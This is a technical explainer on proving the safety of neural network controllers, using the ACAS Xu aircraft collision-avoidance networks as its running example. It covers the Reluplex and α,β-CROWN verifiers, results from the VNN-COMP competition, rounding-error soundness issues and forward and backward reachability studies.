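The strength of the evidence depends on what engineers know about $E$. They know roughly how fast an aircraft can turn, which is enough for a proof that covers every possible turn. They also know from radar how often aircraft turn, which is enough to estimate the failure rate. For camera images, they have no good description of everything that might appear, let alone how often, so both kinds of evidence are weaker. Partly for this reason, Augusta University's NSF-funded project *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* pairs yes-or-no verification with numerical measures of safety. But in 2025 the workshop's list of open problems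 still included a specification language that can express both absolute and statistical requirements.

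## Proving properties of the neural network on its own

The network is the easiest part of a control loop to prove things about, because it is a fixed mathematical function that engineers can write down exactly. For such a proof the environment is just a region $X$ of possible inputs, and the requirement is a condition on the outputs:

$$N(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X,$$

where $N$ is the network and $Y$ the set of acceptable outputs. A program that tries to settle such a claim, called a verifier, either proves it, returns a counterexample or gives up. A verifier is sound if it never calls a false property proved, and complete if it settles every property, given enough time.

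For example, an ACAS Xu network should never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. This is the third of ten properties in *Reluplex*, which are now a standard test set. The input region is

$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad -0.06 \le \theta \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{own} \ge 980,\quad v_{int} \ge 960,$$

with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. An angle of 0.06 radians is about 3.4 degrees, and a relative heading $\psi$ close to $\pi$ means that the aircraft are flying in opposite directions. The output condition is

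$$y_{COC} > \min(y_{WL},\, y_{WR},\, y_{SL},\, y_{SR}),$$

where the five $y$ values are the scores for clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. In these networks the scores are costs, so the advisory with the lowest score wins.

Verifiers usually search for a violation and prove the property by showing that none exists. A violation here is an input in the region for which $y_{COC}$ is no higher than any of the other four scores. These four linear inequalities are easy to handle, but the network's computation of the scores from the inputs is difficult to analyse.

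### Why ReLU units make the problem hard

Each hidden unit of these networks computes a weighted sum $z$ of the values in the previous layer and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU) function, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. If $z$ is positive, the unit is active and outputs $z$, and if $z$ is negative, the unit is inactive and outputs 0.

If the set of active units were fixed, the whole network would be linear, and linear programming, a fast standard method for solving linear inequalities, could determine whether the property holds. But the networks that Reluplex checked have six layers of 50 units, and those 300 units have $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, combinations of active and inactive. Most of these combinations can't occur for any input in the region, but a verifier has to find out which ones can.

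The Reluplex researchers proved that the general problem is NP-complete. It is in the class NP because a claimed violation is easy to check: run the network on that input. It is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. They showed this by turning a well-known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses with three true-or-false terms each, and the question is whether some assignment makes at least one term true in every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU unit is enough to evaluate a clause:

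$$1 - \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)\bigr).$$

The result for each clause is 1 if any of its terms is true and 0 otherwise. The results for $n$ clauses add up to $n$ only if all the clauses hold, so the network can output $n$ exactly when the formula has a solution. A few extra units force the inputs to be close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be a fast method for 3-SAT, and nobody has found one.

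This is a worst-case result, so the networks people actually train may still be much easier to verify. Every practical verifier depends on this.

### How Reluplex searches

Reluplex extends simplex, a classic algorithm for solving linear inequalities. Simplex starts with values that violate some of the constraints and fixes the violations one by one. Reluplex represents each ReLU unit by two variables, $b$ for the value before the ReLU and $f$ for the value after it. It allows $f = \max(0, b)$ to be violated temporarily and fixes it in the same way as the linear constraints.

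The researchers' own example is a network with one input $x$ and two hidden units, where $b_1 = x$, $b_2 = -x$ and the output is $y = f_1 + f_2$. The question is whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at 0:

| Step | $x$ | $b_1$ | $f_1$ | $b_2$ | $f_2$ | $y$ | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $y$ is below 0.5 |
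| Raise $y$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $y \ne f_1 + f_2$ |
| Raise $f_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $f_1 \ne \max(0, b_1)$ |
| Raise $b_1$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $b_1 \ne x$ |
| Raise $x$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $b_2 \ne -x$ |
| Lower $b_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

The input 0.5 is an answer, and Reluplex found it without ever asking which units are active.

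Repairing one unit can break another. Once Reluplex has repaired the same unit five times, it splits the problem into one case with $b \ge 0$ and $f = b$, and another with $b \le 0$ and $f = 0$. It abandons a case when the constraints contradict each other, for example when a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound. If every case ends in a contradiction, no violation exists, so the property holds.

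Reluplex also keeps tightening the bounds on its variables. If it can deduce that $b$ is at least 0.2, that unit is always active and needs no split. In the ACAS Xu experiments, splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the others. This is how Reluplex avoids most of the $2^{300}$ combinations.

The researchers compared Reluplex with existing tools on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours each. It answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, answered three and ran out of time whenever it had to split cases. None of the four general-purpose logic solvers answered more than two.

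### The ten ACAS Xu properties

Some of the ten properties apply to most of the 45 networks and others to just one. The times below are totals over the networks tested:

| | Property | Networks | Outcome | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the cost of "clear of conflict" is at most 1500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 undecided | 109.6 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23.0 |
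| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50.1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | undecided | – |
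| 8 | Large vertical separation, last advisory "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | refuted | 11.1 |
| 9 | Intruder near, last advisory "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 27.7 |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

Of the 171 checks, Reluplex proved the property in 130, refuted it in 36 and left five undecided. The checks it settled took about ten days of computing.

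The 35 refutations of property 2 led to no repairs. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their last advisory, so after a turn command they can rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. The researchers decided this was acceptable, which means the property was wrong, not the networks. Property 8 exposed a real defect, an input for which the network's output differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

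Property 7 was hard partly because its input region is large, including every direction, every heading and every distance up to 60,760 ft. Another experiment, on local robustness, shows how steeply proof time can rise with the size of the region. A network is locally robust at a point if its advisory stays the same whenever each input changes by at most $\delta$. At one of the five points tested, Reluplex proved this in 6 seconds for $\delta = 0.01$ and in about four hours for $\delta = 0.1$.

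The group later replaced Reluplex with Marabou, which handles more kinds of network, analyses whole layers to tighten the bounds on neuron values, and can run on many processors at once. By then other groups were making more progress with an approach that starts by computing these bounds.

### Bound propagation and branch and bound

The verifier calculates a range that is certain to contain the network's output, though it may be wider than the true set of outputs. This range, called an overapproximation, is simpler than the true set, and any property proved for the whole range also holds for the network's actual outputs. If the range is too wide to prove the property, the verifier splits the problem into smaller pieces and tries again.

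A function with two ReLU units is enough to see how this works:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

The claim is that $f$ never exceeds 0.6. (Its true maximum is 0.5, at $x = 0.5$.)

Interval arithmetic is the crudest method. It treats each unit separately, so $\text{ReLU}(x)$ is between 0 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ is between 0 and 0.5, and $f$ is at most $1 - 0 = 1$. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it combines the largest value of the first unit, which requires $x = 1$, with the smallest value of the second, which requires $x \le 0.5$.

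The triangle relaxation bounds each unit's output in terms of $x$. If a unit's input $z$ ranges from a negative number to a positive one, the graph of the ReLU lies inside a triangle. Two sides lie on the lines $0$ and $z$, and the third joins the graph's two end points. For the first unit, the third side gives $\text{ReLU}(x) \le 0.5(x + 1)$. For the second, the lower sides give $\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5) \ge 0$ and $\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5) \ge x - 0.5$. The largest value of $f$ that these inequalities allow is 0.75, at $x = 0.5$, which is better but still above 0.6.

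The proof now splits on the sign of $x$. If $x \le 0$, both units are inactive and $f = 0$. If $x \ge 0$, the first unit equals $x$, so it needs no triangle, and $x - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ has a maximum of 0.5 under the remaining inequalities. Both values are below 0.6, so the claim holds.

This combination of bounding and splitting is called branch and bound. A verifier keeps a list of unsettled pieces, bounds each one, drops those it can prove, and splits the rest. It may split on the state of a unit or divide the input region. Dividing the input region works well for ACAS Xu because there are only five inputs. A separate search for counterexamples usually runs first, since a bound too loose to prove a property doesn't show that the property is false.

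Solving a linear program for every piece would be slow. The verifier α,β-CROWN avoids this by using a single straight line as the lower bound for each unit. For the second unit above, $\alpha(x - 0.5)$ is a valid lower bound for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which gives

$$f(x) \le 0.5(x+1) - 2\alpha(x - 0.5) = 0.5 + \alpha + (0.5 - 2\alpha)\,x.$$

A straight line over an interval always reaches its largest value at one end, so no search is needed. With $\alpha = 0$ the bound is 1, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is 3. With $\alpha = 0.25$ the $x$ term vanishes and the bound is 0.75, the same as the full triangle gives. The α in α,β-CROWN stands for such slopes, which it tunes automatically. The β stands for further adjustable numbers that bring the constraints from earlier splits into the same calculation.

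In a deep network the program carries these lines through all the layers until it has one linear bound in terms of the inputs. The work is mostly matrix multiplication, which suits graphics processors. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. The method also works for functions other than ReLU, as long as they can be enclosed between lines.

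*Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) uses quadratic curves instead of lines to bound a function. It fits the curves to sampled points and then proves that they enclose the function. This helps with smooth functions such as tanh, but the later calculation requires more computation with each additional curve.

### How far verifiers scale

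Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. In 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, eight teams took part, and the main track had 16 sets of problems. A year later it had 24 sets with 3,373 problems in total, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools. These are the top four, along with a deliberately simple one:

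| Tool | Solved | Proved | Refuted | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | none listed |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | none listed |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

SuperSimple searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation, without splitting the problem into subproblems. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Some of that gap arose because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, but most of it probably comes from α,β-CROWN's use of branch and bound.

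The ACAS Xu set now has 186 problems, because the competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks. Each problem has a time limit of 116 seconds, so the whole set takes at most six hours, whereas Reluplex needed ten days for its smaller set.

The networks in the competition range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000. The largest network, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, makes verification look more scalable than it is, because some of its problems change only one pixel of an image and the verifier doesn't have to consider most of the network's behaviour. The competition includes vision transformers with only about 70,000 parameters as a hard case, and their designers had to make them shallow and narrow so that verifiers had a chance of solving the problems. Difficulty depends on the number of parameters, but also on the size of the input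 region, the type of network and how it was trained.

α,β-CROWN's 94% success rate may not carry over to the questions an engineer might ask, because the people who propose problems choose them to fit the time limits and often remove the ones that are too easy. Results for six image classifiers, whose training was intended to make them easier to verify, give a better idea of the limits. With 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties, α,β-CROWN left 5% undecided overall and more than 14% for the worst network. Making the classifiers easier to verify also lowers their accuracy. One of them labels 83.5% of its test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove only 66.0% both correct and robust to changes of 2/255 in each pixel value. At 8/255, a similar network labels 57.2% correctly, and 35.5% were proved both correct and robust.

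### Wrong answers and rounding errors

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. VNN-COMP gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Despite this penalty, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. A new tool called Agate had the most such errors, 955, largely because of a last-minute bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples.

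These counts are only a minimum, because nobody knows the right answer for most problems and the organisers count a "proved" as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. A false proof could go unnoticed if violations of the property are hard to find. Two sets of problems address this. SoundnessBench contains networks with counterexamples that ordinary search methods are unlikely to find. SAT ReLU turns 100 logical formulas with known answers into networks, using units like those in the Reluplex hardness proof.

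Rounding is a problem even for a verifier without bugs. Proofs are usually about real numbers, whereas computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, $(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000$ gives 0, but doing the same sum in a different order gives 1. The network on the aircraft therefore computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof. Reluplex used floating-point numbers for speed. It measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 simplex steps and recalculated its equations if the error was above $10^{-6}$, but the researchers said this did not guarantee soundness.

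*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that an attacker can use rounding errors to construct images that a verified network misclassifies. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic on the computer they run on and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, so for engineers who train their own, rounding mostly threatens properties that hold by a tiny margin. The risk is greater for a buyer who receives a network from an untrusted supplier. The remedies are to model the rounding in both the proof and the deployed software, or to use networks that calculate with integers.

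The competition used to accept counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could get credit for proving a property and another for refuting it. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to satisfy the property's input conditions exactly. If its output falls short of a violation by up to $10^{-4}$, the counterexample still earns points but no longer invalidates another tool's proof.

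Bugs would matter less if verifiers had to produce a proof that a separate program could check. In the example with two ReLU units, the proof for the case $x \ge 0$ is very short. Adding $\text{ReLU}(x-0.5) \ge 0$ to $\text{ReLU}(x-0.5) \ge x - 0.5$ gives $2\,\text{ReLU}(x-0.5) \ge x - 0.5$, so $f(x) \le 0.5$. A checker only has to add up the inequalities it is given and confirm that the cases cover every possibility, which takes far less code than finding the proof. But full proofs can be long, because every case needs its own part, and Reluplex made over 1.5 million splits for property 1 alone. The Reluplex researchers listed checkable proofs as future work in 2017. Several groups have published methods, but in 2026 Ladner and colleagues still call checkable proofs a longer-term goal for the competition.

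Vibecheck strengthens the case for such proofs. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code, and it came second in the competition. Its record there is clean, but the answers to most of the problems are unknown, so a checkable proof would be a better reason to trust it.

### From the network to the flight

If the verifier is right and the rounding is harmless, Property 3 guarantees that the network outputs a turn advisory when an intruder is approaching head-on from 1,500 to 1,800 ft away. But at the speeds in the property, the two aircraft meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn that starts immediately moves the aircraft only about 22 ft sideways in that time, and it needs 500 ft to avoid an NMAC. Property 5 requires "strong right" when the intruder is 250 to 400 ft away and vertical separation is already lost,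 so the NMAC has probably happened by the time the property applies.

Both properties are sensible checks, since a network that failed them would be badly wrong. But each proof covers one network at one moment, and during an encounter the system switches between several networks as $\tau$ and the last advisory change. The proofs also don't account for errors in the inputs. Katz and colleagues point out that estimates of an intruder's direction from its radio signals have errors that persist over time, so the network may get similarly wrong inputs for several seconds. *Reluplex* left open whether following the networks' advisories prevents collisions, and Bak and Tran later found closed-loop cases in which it doesn't.

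Checks on the network alone are still useful to engineers. They cover inputs that fall between simulated encounters, and they can catch a real fault, as with property 8. They now take little enough computation to repeat after every retraining. They can also provide the guarantee about the network that a contract between components needs. A proof about the network alone can fully answer a question that depends only on the network's output, such as whether it always ignores very distant traffic.

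Li and colleagues apply the bounding method beyond the network by combining the controller and the vehicle's equations of motion into a single function, which takes the current state and returns the next one. α,β-CROWN can then bound the states the vehicle could be in one step later. The same calculation can check the inequalities in a certificate, a function of the state whose properties prove that the closed loop is stable or safe.

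## Proving safety of the whole control loop by reachability

Reachability analysis extends proofs from a single network decision to a whole encounter by following sets of states through time. The reachable set contains every state the closed loop can enter from a given set of starting states. If it contains no unsafe states, which here are NMACs, then no encounter possible under the model can end in an NMAC.

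### Working forward from the starting states

The forward method begins with a set $R_0$ of all the states in which an encounter might start. It then repeats three steps:

1. Bound the commands that the network can give anywhere in the current set, for example by bound propagation.
2. Push the set through the vehicle's equations of motion, allowing every command within those bounds and every disturbance in $E$.
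3. Check whether the new set overlaps the unsafe states. If it doesn't, make it the current set and start again.

With $U(R_t)$ for the bounds on the commands and $W$ for the possible disturbances, each new set has to satisfy

$$R_{t+1} \supseteq \{\, f(x,u,w) : x \in R_t,\; u \in U(R_t),\; w \in W \,\}.$$

The sign $\supseteq$ means that the new set contains everything on the right and may contain more. Exact sets soon become too complicated to store, so programs use overapproximations. If an overapproximation contains no unsafe states, the system is safe. If it contains some, the system may really reach them, or they may be only among the extra states that the overapproximation added.

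A reachability analysis of 30 steps normally proves safety only for those 30 steps. But if the reachable set stops changing, the vehicle can't reach any new states, so the proof holds for all later times too.

Most of this work combines a network verifier with existing tools for equations of motion. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) also lists studies that model the vehicle with a second network, join it to the controller and verify the two together. The proof then depends on how well the second network matches the vehicle.

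### How errors build up

Suppose a vehicle has a single state variable $x$, which starts somewhere between −1 and 1, and moves according to

$$x' = x + 0.5u, \qquad u = -x.$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $x' = 0.5x$, so the true set halves at every step. A program that bounds the controller first and the vehicle afterwards has only two facts to work with: $x$ lies between −1 and 1, and so does $u$. It has to allow $x = 1$ together with $u = 1$, although the controller would output −1 there, and the new limit becomes 1.5. The same thing happens at every later step:

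| Step | Limit on $x$ with $u$ treated as independent | Limit with $u = -x$, give or take 0.1 | True limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.325 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 0.213 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 5.06 | 0.156 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 7.59 | 0.128 | 0.031 |

After five steps the crude limit is over 240 times too large, which makes a vehicle that is settling towards zero look as if it might be diverging. The middle column is closer to what a verifier can achieve with a real network, which it can seldom describe exactly. This column uses the linear relation $u = -x$ with an error of up to 0.1. The limit on $x$ then falls towards 0.1, because each step halves the previous limit and adds 0.05 for the error in $u$.

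To keep the dependence, a program has to store sets in a form that records how $x$ and $u$ vary together. A zonotope does this by writing every quantity in terms of shared variables $\alpha_i$:

$$x = c + \sum_i g_i\,\alpha_i, \qquad -1 \le \alpha_i \le 1,$$

where $c$ is the centre of the set and each $g_i$ is a fixed vector. In the example $x = \alpha_1$ and $u = -\alpha_1$, so $x' = \alpha_1 - 0.5\alpha_1 = 0.5\alpha_1$, which is exactly right. The error of 0.1 would be a second term, $0.1\alpha_2$. A zonotope can't represent the bend in a ReLU unit exactly, so every unit that might be either active or inactive adds another such term.

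Star sets use the same formula but allow any linear inequalities between the $\alpha_i$. This lets them represent a ReLU unit exactly by splitting the set into a piece with $\alpha_1 \ge 0$, where the unit outputs $\alpha_1$, and a piece with $\alpha_1 \le 0$, where it outputs 0. Bak and Tran note that star sets can give the exact reachable set for a ReLU network and a vehicle with linear equations, but that this takes a great deal of computation when the starting set is large. The number of pieces can double with every unit whose input could be either positive or negative.

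Taylor models are useful for smooth curves. They store a polynomial in the $\alpha_i$ plus an interval for whatever the polynomial leaves out. If the controller were $u = -\sin x$, with $x = \alpha$ between −1 and 1, the next state would be

$$x' = 0.5\alpha + \frac{\alpha^3}{12} + r, \qquad |r| \le 0.0042.$$

A zonotope would have to replace the cubic term by a straight line and add the difference to its error.

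Plain boxes also lose accuracy when a vehicle turns. If a program rotates a square by 3 degrees and draws a new upright square around it, the new square is 5% wider. In a strong turn of 3 degrees per second, with a new box every second, the box reaches 4.4 times its original width after 30 seconds, even though the true set has only rotated.

Analysing several steps at once also helps. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, put the equations for consecutive steps into a single optimisation problem to avoid enclosing the intermediate set in a box. Each extra step adds another copy of the network to the problem, so they combine single-step and multi-step analysis.

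### Working backward from a collision

The backward method starts with the unsafe states, finds the states that could have led to them one step earlier, and repeats this for each new set of states. If it reaches a possible starting state, that state can lead to a collision. If no new earlier states remain and it has not reached a starting state, the system is safe. Working backward avoids analysing the many encounters in which the aircraft never come near each other.

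When a system has disturbances, an "earlier state" can mean one from which the system may reach the target or one from which it must. Suppose $x' = 0.5x + w$ with $|w| \le 0.1$, and the target is every $x'$ between −0.5 and 0.5. From $x = 1.2$ the system may reach the target, but only if $w = -0.1$. It must reach the target only if $x$ is between −0.8 and 0.8. For an unsafe target, engineers need every state from which the system may reach it, and they can safely overestimate that set. For a goal, such as a landing pad, they need the states from which the system must reach it, and any approximation of that set has to be an underestimate.

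The main obstacle to working backwards from a target is that a network can't be run in reverse, because many inputs give the same output. Akinwande and colleagues start with the vehicle's whole operating domain as a rough estimate of the earlier states. An optimiser then finds the smallest and largest values each state variable can take if the next state is to be in the target. These values define a smaller box, which gives tighter bounds on the network, and the calculation repeats until the box stops shrinking much. In a test on controlling an aircraft's orientation, repeating the calculation made the box about 200 times smaller.

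Bak and Tran round the aircraft's state to a grid before it enters the network. The network then has a finite list of possible inputs, so a program can run it on every one it needs instead of bounding its outputs. They first cover the NMAC region with 1,267,200 small sets, one for each combination of position, heading, speeds, last advisory and whether the aircraft are flying level. Each set fixes the last advisory and therefore the turn rate, so the program can run the equations of motion back one second without approximation. It then runs the network on each grid point in the earlier set and keeps the points where the network would have given that advisory.

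The program repeats this until no earlier states are left or until the intruder is more than 60,760 ft away, outside the system's range. In the second case, it picks a starting point and simulates the encounter forward with the original network, without rounding. If the simulation produces an NMAC, it is a genuine counterexample. If not, the program halves the grid spacing and tries again.

### Three studies of collision avoidance networks

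Three groups have used these methods on networks that command turns. Julian and Kochenderfer built HorizontalCAS, an open-source system modelled on an early version of ACAS Xu. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (2020), Irfan, Julian and colleagues trained networks on a prototype table for ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. Bak and Tran analysed the original 45 ACAS Xu networks.

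| | HorizontalCAS (2019) | ACAS sXu prototype (2020) | ACAS Xu prototype (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40, each with 5 layers of 25 units | 50, each with 5 layers of 30 units | 45, each with 6 layers of 50 units |
| Speed of own aircraft | 200 ft/s | 186 ft/s | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Speed of intruder | 185 ft/s | 142 ft/s | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Intruder's path in the main result | straight | straight | straight |
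| Strong turn | 3.5 degrees per second | 3.5 degrees per second | 3 degrees per second |
| Sensors in the main result | perfect | perfect | perfect |
| Method | forward, 74.1 million cells | forward, 34.6 million cells | backward, rounded states |
| Verdict | safe | safe | unsafe |

All three main results also assume that the aircraft follows each advisory immediately and exactly.

Both forward studies divide the possible positions and headings into small cells. The verifier ReluVal finds which of the five advisories the networks could give in each cell. The analysis then moves the cell forward by one second under each possible advisory and marks every cell the result touches as reachable. This ignores which states within a cell lead to which advisory, but small cells limit the resulting overestimate. The HorizontalCAS analysis took 14.8 billion queries and 227 processor-hours. The reachable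 set stopped changing 115 seconds after the aircraft lost vertical separation, so the proof covers all later times. The intruder never came closer than 1,046 ft.

Irfan and colleagues' results depended on cell size. Their analysis couldn't rule out an NMAC with 6.86 million cells, but it proved a separation of 1,000 ft with 34.6 million cells on the same networks. They had also checked the networks for local robustness and found that only 67% of the sampled volume was robust in one of them. The closed loop was still safe, at least at this pair of speeds, because a wrong advisory matters only if it leads to a collision.

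They ran the same analysis on the original table, which makes this one of the few direct comparisons between a network and the rules it replaced. The proved separation was 781 ft for the table and 1,000 ft for the networks. When both aircraft could deviate from their assumed turn rates by 0.1 degrees per second, the figures fell to 410 ft and 819 ft, so only the networks were proved safe. The table's lower figures may come from looser bounds, so they don't show that it is more dangerous, but the results suggest that compression did no harm in the cases they examined.

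### How easily the proofs break

The HorizontalCAS proof failed for both the table and the networks when Julian and Kochenderfer loosened the turn rates slightly, to a tolerance of 0.2 degrees per second. They then retrained the networks to alert more often and proved the new ones safe at that tolerance. But the model used to design HorizontalCAS lets the intruder turn at up to 1 degree per second, so the proof covers much gentler behaviour than the system was built for. The design model allows for a very unlikely NMAC, but a safety proof has to rule out every NMAC, so the researchers had to narrow the range of behaviour until none was possible.

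When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed the sensors' measured position to be wrong by 5% of the distance to the intruder, the network queries took about 100 times longer and the proof failed. In many cells the networks could give either "strong left" or "strong right", whatever the last advisory was, so in the model the aircraft could keep switching between left and right turns until it met the intruder.

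VerticalCAS, their system for climbs and descents, was safe against an intruder in level flight, even if the pilot's acceleration differed from the assumed value by 5 ft/s². But when the pilot could take up to three seconds to respond, many NMACs became reachable. If the pilot was still following an old climb advisory after the system had advised a descent, the aircraft could end up above the intruder, and the system would then reverse its advice. Adding a rule against a second reversal restored the safety proof. This result is useful to an engineer because it connects the failure to one specific behaviour and shows that a simple change removes it.

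### Why the verdicts differ

Most of the disagreement comes from the aircraft speeds that each study allowed. Both forward studies fix the speeds, with the aircraft that has the avoidance system slightly faster than the intruder. Bak and Tran allowed the full range of speeds for which the networks had been trained, and usually found an NMAC in less than a minute. In many of their counterexamples, the aircraft with the avoidance system is slow and the intruder is fast.

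They also tested this explanation by fixing the speeds at 200 and 185 ft/s, as in the HorizontalCAS study. The larger ACAS Xu networks were then safe too, provided that the states were rounded to the grid, so the two studies agree where they overlap. The proof took 61 seconds on a server with 128 virtual processors, or at most 2.2 processor-hours.

Julian and Kochenderfer could in principle have included a range of speeds, but they would have needed far more cells. Dividing the speeds as coarsely as Bak and Tran first did, into 11 bands for one aircraft and 12 for the other, would increase the number of cells from 74 million to almost 10 billion. At the same processing time per cell, that would take about 30,000 processor-hours, and the bands, each 100 ft/s wide, would probably be too coarse for a proof. Irfan and colleagues proved safety for one pair of speeds out of the 72 in their table.

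An aircraft slower than the intruder can still avoid a collision. In the extreme case, an aircraft flying at 100 ft/s meets an intruder head-on at 1,200 ft/s. They close the 60,760 ft between them in about 47 seconds, and a strong turn held for 30 of those seconds moves the aircraft about 1,900 ft off the intruder's path. But in Stony Brook University's *Verifying Neural Networks to Avoid Air-to-Air Collisions*, Bak explains that he and Tran assumed the intruder flies straight because a faster intruder can always turn towards the other aircraft.

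Some of the counterexamples point to faults in the networks. In one, a fast intruder comes up from behind while the slower aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the avoidance system turns the slower aircraft back into danger. The collision would not have happened without the system. A risk ratio can hide such cases, because a system that prevents many NMACs and causes a few still gets a good score.

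Another counterexample lasts 159 seconds and involves an intruder flying at only 390 ft/s. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory changes from "weak left" to "strong right", just as the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft and its bearing jumps from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the bearing a strong candidate for the cause. The networks in the two forward studies take the intruder's position as $x$ and $y$ coordinates, which have no such jump. The researchers chose these coordinates to get tighter bounds, but the choice may also have made the networks safer.

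### How far each verdict goes

Bak and Tran's "unsafe" is the best supported of the three verdicts, because it rests on counterexamples found under favourable assumptions. To compare their search with simulation, they ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters, drawing speeds and directions uniformly from the whole operating range. An average batch contained 17 NMACs when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but there was about one NMAC in every 14 batches when they started at different altitudes. Real traffic would give different figures, since it isn't spread evenly over all speeds.

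The simulations also missed whole types of failure. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the own aircraft never flew faster than 343 ft/s in a simulated NMAC, but the backward search found an NMAC at 964 ft/s. A designer who relied on the simulations might have concluded that fast aircraft were safe.

Bak and Tran also prove that the system is safe for every intruder speed if the aircraft flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. The proof covers the version that rounds its inputs, so the rounding would have to be installed on the aircraft as well. They think this could appeal to certifiers, because the network would then behave like a large lookup table, usually with a small loss of performance. The network was meant to replace such a table, and the aircraft would still not have to store one in memory.

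The more serious condition is that their program checks for NMACs only once a second. Two aircraft approaching at a combined 2,400 ft/s cross the 1,000 ft wide danger zone in less than half a second, so an NMAC could happen between checks. Bak and Tran say that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets. The problem is smaller for HorizontalCAS, whose aircraft close at no more than 385 ft/s. If they are at least 1,046 ft apart at every check, they stay at least 850 ft apart between checks.

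None of the three studies covers a complete collision avoidance system. Their main results use a single exact state, whereas ACAS X weighs several possible states. The results also cover only turns, although Katz and colleagues note that the drone versions of ACAS X can command a climb or descent at the same time as a turn. A vertical manoeuvre might prevent some of the collisions that Bak and Tran found.

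Other researchers have applied forward methods to the 45 ACAS Xu networks, but Bak and Tran point out that this work covered only specific scenarios with small starting sets. To make such results comparable, *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air* proposes ten closed-loop properties for the five networks that apply when both aircraft are at the same altitude.

### Combining the two directions

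Forward sets tend to get looser with every step, and backward steps usually take more computation, so FABRIC, by Akinwande and colleagues, combines the two. For a 50-step plan, it might compute 47 steps forward and 3 backward. The system is safe if no forward set contains an unsafe state and the last one also contains no state from which the system could still reach an unsafe state. Proving that the system reaches a goal requires the last forward set to lie entirely inside the set of states from which the system must reach that goal.

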